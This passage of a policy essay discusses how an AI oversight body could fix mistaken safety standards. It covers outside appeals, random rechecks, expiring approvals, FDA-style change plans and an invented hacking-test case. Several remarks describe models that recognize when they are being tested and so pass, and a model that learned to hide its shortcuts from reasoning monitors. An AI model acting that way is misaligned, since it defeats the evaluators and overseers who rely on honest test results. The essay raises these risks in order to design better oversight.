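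Private testers also need protection from the companies they test. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically underreported pollution. When researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them fixed fees from a common pool, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers' safety practices, so it will soon have to decide who picks the auditors.

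The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also try to make a commission's policies more stable through its voting rules. If changing a policy took four votes out of five, at least one member of the minority party would normally have to agree. This rule would have prevented most of the labor board's reversals, but it would also make it harder to correct real mistakes, and a president could fire the minority members, as happened at the FTC. A commission left without a quorum could not change anything. The labor board was in that position for most of 2025, after the president fired one of its three remaining members.

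## Which of the courts' methods could an AI oversight body use?

An AI oversight body could use most of the courts' methods for correcting mistakes, but it would have to alter nearly all of them. Courts developed these methods for disputes in which the loser knows about the decision and the facts do not change. With AI, people harmed by a bad standard often do not know about it, and the systems change within months. An oversight body could also use expiry dates and changes approved in advance, which courts lack.

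### Appeals by outsiders

Appeals depend on the losing party to complain, as in Shavell's model, and a developer will not complain that its own system passed. The right to appeal would therefore have to extend to others with evidence that an approved system is dangerous, such as researchers, customers, rival developers and the developer's own staff. They should be able to challenge the test as well as the approval. Otherwise the body could withdraw its approval of one system and go on approving others with the same faulty test.

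An open right of appeal could overwhelm a small body, and a developer could use it to delay a competitor's release. Shavell's quick look would limit the workload. Staff would answer each short request with reasons within, say, 30 days, and only a well-supported request would lead to a full review. If the approval stayed in force while a request was pending, unless the body suspended it, a developer could not delay a competitor's release just by filing one.

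Many victims still wouldn't know that they had anything to appeal. Utility regulators have a similar problem. No single household loses enough from a higher electricity price to hire a lawyer, so many US states pay a consumer advocate to argue against the increases. An oversight body could have an advocate too, whose job is to review test results and appeal approvals. The advocate would need a budget that the body does not control.

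### Random rechecks

Random checks can find errors that nobody complains about, and they suit AI better than courts because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. Evaluators can retest that copy two years later with better methods, whereas a retrial years later has to rely on faded memories.

Random sampling is less useful when a body makes few decisions. Suppose a body approves 40 systems a year, four of them wrongly, and rechecks eight at random. Even if every recheck is accurate, there is a 39 percent chance that the eight include none of the four. Sampling is more useful for hiring tools or medical software, which a body might approve in the hundreds. There are so few of the most advanced general models that a body could recheck all of them every year.

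The failed audit at the Board of Veterans' Appeals suggests that the staff who do the rechecks should not answer to the people whose accuracy they measure. They should also use newer methods than the original evaluators did, because repeating a faulty test gives the same wrong answer. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could pass both times, so the staff would also need records of how the system has behaved in real use.

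### Reasons and dissents

A body with several members could publish its reasons and any dissent with each standard. Unlike courts, it could also ask dissenters to make predictions that would test their objections. Judges mostly disagree about what a text means, so later events rarely prove a dissent right or wrong. An evaluator who thinks a test is too weak can predict, for example, that within a year a model that passed it will help someone carry out a real cyberattack.

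Publishing reasons is harder for an AI oversight body than for a court because the reasons can reveal trade secrets or dangerous information. A reasonable minimum is METR's practice at Anthropic of telling readers that something is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. A full explanation of a test can also teach developers how to pass it. If the body expects a lawsuit, its members may keep their doubts to themselves, since a developer's lawyers would quote them.

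### Disagreements with a deadline

Evaluators who test the same model separately can expose each other's mistakes, as circuit courts do. But the Supreme Court leaves about two thirds of circuit splits unresolved, and an AI model may be obsolete long before anyone resolves a disagreement about it. An oversight body would need a duty to settle such disagreements by a fixed date.

When evaluators disagree, an oversight body might give them two weeks to agree on an experiment that would show which of them is right. If they cannot, it could decide the matter itself and explain its reasons. Until the dispute is settled, it could act on the more worrying result. This gives the most cautious evaluator a temporary veto, which is tolerable for a few weeks but not for a year.

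Evaluators under pressure to agree may give in too easily, like the Ninth Circuit panel that gave up the correct view of heat-sensing cameras. Each should therefore submit its findings before seeing the others'. Even then, they may all make the same mistakes. Some evaluators now use AI models to grade other AI models, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites preprints suggesting that graders from different model families share errors. Graders from three companies may therefore provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

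Some disagreements, such as METR's with Anthropic over the speed of the company's research, don't have to be decided in either side's favor, because the sensible response is to replace the threshold.

### A stated test for dropping a standard

The Supreme Court's list of reasons for overruling a precedent has no weights and may not be complete. An oversight body could publish a better list on the day it adopts a standard, restricted to questions that evidence can answer:

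1. Have models that passed gone on to do what the test was meant to catch?
2. Do two competent evaluators get the same result when they apply it to the same model?
3. Are the assumptions behind it still true?
4. What would people who planned around it lose, and would a transition period cover the loss?
5. Is a better test ready?

Like Kozel's approach to precedent, the list leaves out whether the original reasoning was poor, because new members of a body will usually think their predecessors reasoned badly. The list would also give a US agency a ready explanation if a court asked why the agency had changed its policy.

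The list could still mislead, because a useless test can go years without a visible failure if serious harm is rare. A developer that dislikes the test's likely replacement also has a reason to report fewer incidents, so the oversight body would need its own way of finding them.

### Systems already on the market

An oversight body that tightens a standard has to decide whether the new standard applies to systems that passed the old one, much as courts decide whether a new rule applies to old convictions. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act mostly spares such systems. It exempts high-risk systems already on sale until their design changes significantly, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gave developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 two extra years to comply.

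The exemption for high-risk systems protects companies that planned around the old law, but it also encourages them to rush products out before the deadline and leave them unimproved afterwards. It is hard to apply to AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision and may change their behavior without anyone redesigning them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of when such drift counts as a "substantial modification" under the Act. It concludes that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

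A better default would be to apply the new standard to every system still in use, after a grace period that is shorter for more dangerous systems. Correcting software is usually easier than retrying a murder case, because the developer can update every copy it runs. But the body would need to know where the systems are. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models, with penalties for businesses that buy an unregistered one. The government could then quickly stop most commercial use of a model by suspending its registration. Neither updates nor suspension would recall a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, since anyone may have kept a copy.

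### Approvals that lapse

A precedent stays in force until someone overturns it. Aviation has a different default for the software tools that engineers use to check aircraft software. Before a company can rely on such a tool in place of a human check, it has to qualify the tool by showing that it works. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes what happens when the company wants to use the tool again.

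If nothing has changed, the old qualification carries over. If the company has moved the tool to a new environment, such as a different computer system, it must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the company must work out which parts of the old qualification the change affects and redo them. Whether a change matters depends on whether the tool's results still support the safety claim, not on the size of the change. In each case the company, not the regulator, has the burden of proving whether the approval still holds.

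Zietsman wants the written instructions and policies that govern AI systems to include an expiry condition, which could be a date, an event or the failure of an assumption. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, illustrates the third. Engineers can verify that its neural network gives the same answers as an approved table, but the table assumes perfect sensors and other aircraft that cooperate. If those assumptions fail, the safety argument fails too, even though the network still matches the table. An AI test could also state its assumptions, including that the model does not recognize that it is being tested.

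Zietsman scored 34 such AI documents, and none gave any condition under which it would expire. The sample is small and Zietsman designed the scoring method, but harsh scoring would not easily explain why every document lacked one. The analogy with aviation also has limits. Aviation's wider method traces each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for a neural network, and Zietsman regards the assumption trigger as the least developed of the three.

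The consequences of expiry matter as much as the date. If an approval lapses, the developer has to apply again, so delay hurts the developer, who can do something about it. If a safety requirement lapses without a replacement, developers no longer have to meet it, so its opponents need only stall the review. A stricter temporary requirement should therefore replace it, or the original should stay in force while the body is obliged to give the public a decision by a fixed date. Renewal can also become a formality, as it may with the European Commission's self-renewing powers to update the AI Act.

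### Changes approved in advance

US federal courts cannot give advisory opinions, so nobody can ask them in advance whether a planned product will be legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can give something close to an advance ruling for medical devices that use AI. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) explains that this is needed because regulators designed approval for products that stay the same, while some AI systems keep changing after release.

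Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors in X-rays and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. The company can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA, listing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as success. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the agency's nonbinding guidance recommends that the company record any change that fails the plan's criteria and not release it. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) cites Article 43(4), under which changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the developer specified them at the first assessment.

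Rost considers these plans the most transferable of the AI oversight arrangements he compared. An advanced developer could agree with a regulator on danger thresholds, test methods and conditions for outside review, and would submit any change beyond them to the regulator. Companies' own safety frameworks look similar, but each company enforces its own.

Rost argues that the plans stop working when the system can game their boundaries. A plan might let an update go out whenever the new version refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests in a test. If the model has learned to recognize the test, every update will pass, and nobody will review them because the plan doesn't require it. The FDA's experience doesn't show how to prevent this. Rost reports that the agency had authorized more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, none of them generative. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical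 AI* recounts that in a 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, the agency asked how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another one. US banking regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on models.

The same method could constrain an AI oversight body. The body could announce that it may replace up to a quarter of a test's questions every six months without consulting anyone, but that any other change needs a full consultation. Developers could plan for these changes, and the questions would stay current.

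### Would a new institution do better?

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes a new institution, an AI Court, instead of adding court methods to existing ones. Citizens would help write principles and then ratify them, and developers would have to train every advanced model in the country on them. Anyone who thought an AI system had broken a principle could sue. The court's rulings would go into a public collection of cases, which developers would use to train later models. For instance, if the court found that a lending system had refused qualified applicants from minority neighborhoods, later models could learn from that case.

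The AI Court would give people harmed by AI somewhere to complain. But Abiri accepts that it is better suited to training new models than to controlling those already in use, because continually retraining them would be too expensive. Multinational companies may be reluctant to adapt their models to each country's principles, and small countries may be unable to make them do so. In the United States, requiring companies to train models on official principles might count as compelled speech, like the flag salute in *Barnette*. Precedents would also be hard to overrule, because models trained on a discarded ruling would keep following it, much as lower courts keep citing decisions that Congress has overridden.

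Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while the industry bodies that have the skill lack the authority to settle questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination. Under their plan, the government would set the required outcomes, such as a crash rate for self-driving cars below that of human drivers, and license several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators.

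One objection is that regulators competing for customers will compete to be lenient. Hadfield replies that a private regulator that misses the government's targets would lose its license and all its customers, and that the government can close one regulator if there are others. By contrast, a single private body, FINRA, polices American stockbrokers. But several credit rating agencies were registered with the US government and competing before 2008, and they still gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed. The threat of closure also works only if the government can see the failure. It can count car crashes, but it cannot measure how much a chatbot has raised the risk of a biological attack until one happens. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

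Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser emphasize habits more than structures. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they argue that both sides of the AI debate act as if lawmakers had only one chance to regulate. In the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. Waiting for certainty does not solve the problem, because not acting is also a decision. They want regulators to collect evidence and adjust throughout the life of a rule, and to review how well they learn. The advice is good, but it sets no deadline and gives no one the right to demand a change. They acknowledge that institutions prefer stability, so a body with neither would probably go on as before.

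In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on their ability to act later. They recommend reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, better hiring, rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, and definitions that an agency can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version.

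They consider the objections that agencies with new powers may use them too eagerly or against political enemies, and that flexible rules weaken democratic control. They reply that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. Such supervision protects less when the elected officials are themselves abusing the power. A conditional rule also needs someone to decide that its condition has occurred, which is hard if the evidence is as close as it was between METR and Anthropic. Companies also rely on the absence of rules. By the time a government is ready to act, companies may have invested so much that it hesitates, as Wilf-Townsend fears judges will over copyright.

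### An invented example, day by day

In this invented case, a national AI office tests whether models can help people break into computer networks. Each model gets 100 hacking tasks, with 30 minutes per task. A model that solves more than 20 may go on sale only with safeguards, such as identity checks for users who ask for hacking help. Four models called Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood are on the market, and only Dogwood needs the safeguards.

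On day 1, a university team files a request for review. The team had given Birch common hacking tools, and the model broke into 9 of 20 copies of a typical hospital network. By day 4 the office's staff have repeated two of the break-ins, so the office opens a full review and notifies all four developers.

On day 12, two evaluators who have not seen each other's work report on Birch. One got it into 8 of the 20 networks and the other into 3. They have two weeks to find out why their results differ.

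On day 14 the office's five members vote four to one for an interim rule instead of waiting. The rule lowers the limit from 20 tasks to 10 for at most 90 days. Birch and Cedar now need the safeguards, and their developers have a week to add them. The dissenting member writes that there is no evidence for the number 10 and predicts that Cedar will turn out to be harmless.

On day 22 the evaluators explain their disagreement. One had let Birch work on each network for eight hours, while the other had stopped it after 30 minutes, as the official test does. When the second evaluator allows eight hours, Birch also gets into 8 networks. The office repeats its own test with the longer limit and has the results on day 30.

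| Model | Tasks solved in 30 minutes each | Tasks solved in 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 6 | 7 |
| Birch | 15 | 44 |
| Cedar | 18 | 19 |
| Dogwood | 31 | 52 |

The limit of 20 was reasonable, but the time allowed was too short. The dissenter was right about Cedar, and the office exempts it on day 33, twelve days after the safeguards took effect. On day 36 the office publishes a draft of the final rule with its evidence and allows 30 days for comments. Developers complain about the cost of longer tests. Hospitals ask the office to recheck the models it approved in earlier years, and it agrees.

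On day 80 the office adopts the final rule. Models get eight hours for each task, and the limit returns to 20. The rule expires after a year, or sooner if a model that passed takes part in a real break-in or if doubling the time again raises any model's score by more than ten tasks. It applies to all four models at once, because Birch's developer added the safeguards on day 21.

The 80 days exclude the months when Birch was on sale before anyone tried it on a hospital network. The case is also simple, because the evaluators could trace their disagreement to a setting. If they had suspected that Birch recognized the test, more time would not have settled their disagreement. A US agency would also need clear legal authority to impose the interim rule before taking comments.

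### Quicker to tighten than to loosen?

The invented office tightened its rule in two weeks and took longer to confirm what should replace it. An oversight body could go further and make standards permanently easier to tighten than to loosen, for example by requiring three of five votes to tighten and four to loosen. A standard that is too lax may allow irreversible harm, while one that is too strict mostly causes delay. A slower process for loosening might also make up for the missing complaints from people at risk.

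Errors add up when a body corrects lax limits more readily than strict ones. Suppose that each year it makes two mistakes that leave a limit one point too lax and two that leave it one point too strict. If it corrects both of the lax ones but only one of the strict ones, the limit will be ten points too strict after a decade. Overly strict rules can also cause deaths. Winter and Bullock argue that overregulation of nuclear power left people breathing polluted air and probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Large companies may welcome strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Members who know that a tighter rule will be hard to undo may hesitate to adopt it when the evidence is still thin, which is when speed matters most.

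It isn't always clear which change makes a rule tighter. Google accidentally penalized what a model wrote in its reasoning, which looked like a stricter rule but taught the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. An oversight body can reduce this problem by limiting opposite errors at the same time. China's 2024 technical standard for generative AI, as Hadfield and Clark describe it, requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

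The best compromise is probably to let a body tighten rules quickly but only temporarily, so that it can respond to an emergency without making every emergency rule permanent. A tightened rule would lapse after, say, 90 days unless the body confirmed it with as much evidence as it would need to loosen a rule. Lapsing is safe here because the old standard would come back into force.

### What should be hard to change

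Fast revision has drawbacks even when each revision is sensible. Every review is another chance to lobby, and large developers can afford to attend all of them while small civil society groups cannot. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recount in The Regulatory Review that after the European Commission announced it would revise the AI Act, groups that had worked for years to pass the Act feared losing what they had won. A body that often reverses its decisions may also become like the US labor board, whose answers depended on who had won the last election.

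Some commitments, such as a developer's promise to pause if it cannot make a model safe, are useful only if they are hard to change. The independence of evaluators, the duty to publish reasons and the right of outsiders to appeal also need to be hard to change, because the people those rules constrain will always have an argument for relaxing them. One protection is a long delay between deciding on a change and applying it. If a developer had to give a year's notice before dropping its promise to pause, it could not drop the promise to release a model it had just finished.

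Technical details belong in the rules that a body can change quickly. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models at a late stage. This was fairly easy because they had not yet passed the Act. A hard-to-change rule can also be a mistake, and correcting it is then slow, as it was with the income tax amendment. That is a reason to keep such rules few and to have them cover who decides and who may object. New technology is less likely to make those rules obsolete than a threshold based on the number of training operations.
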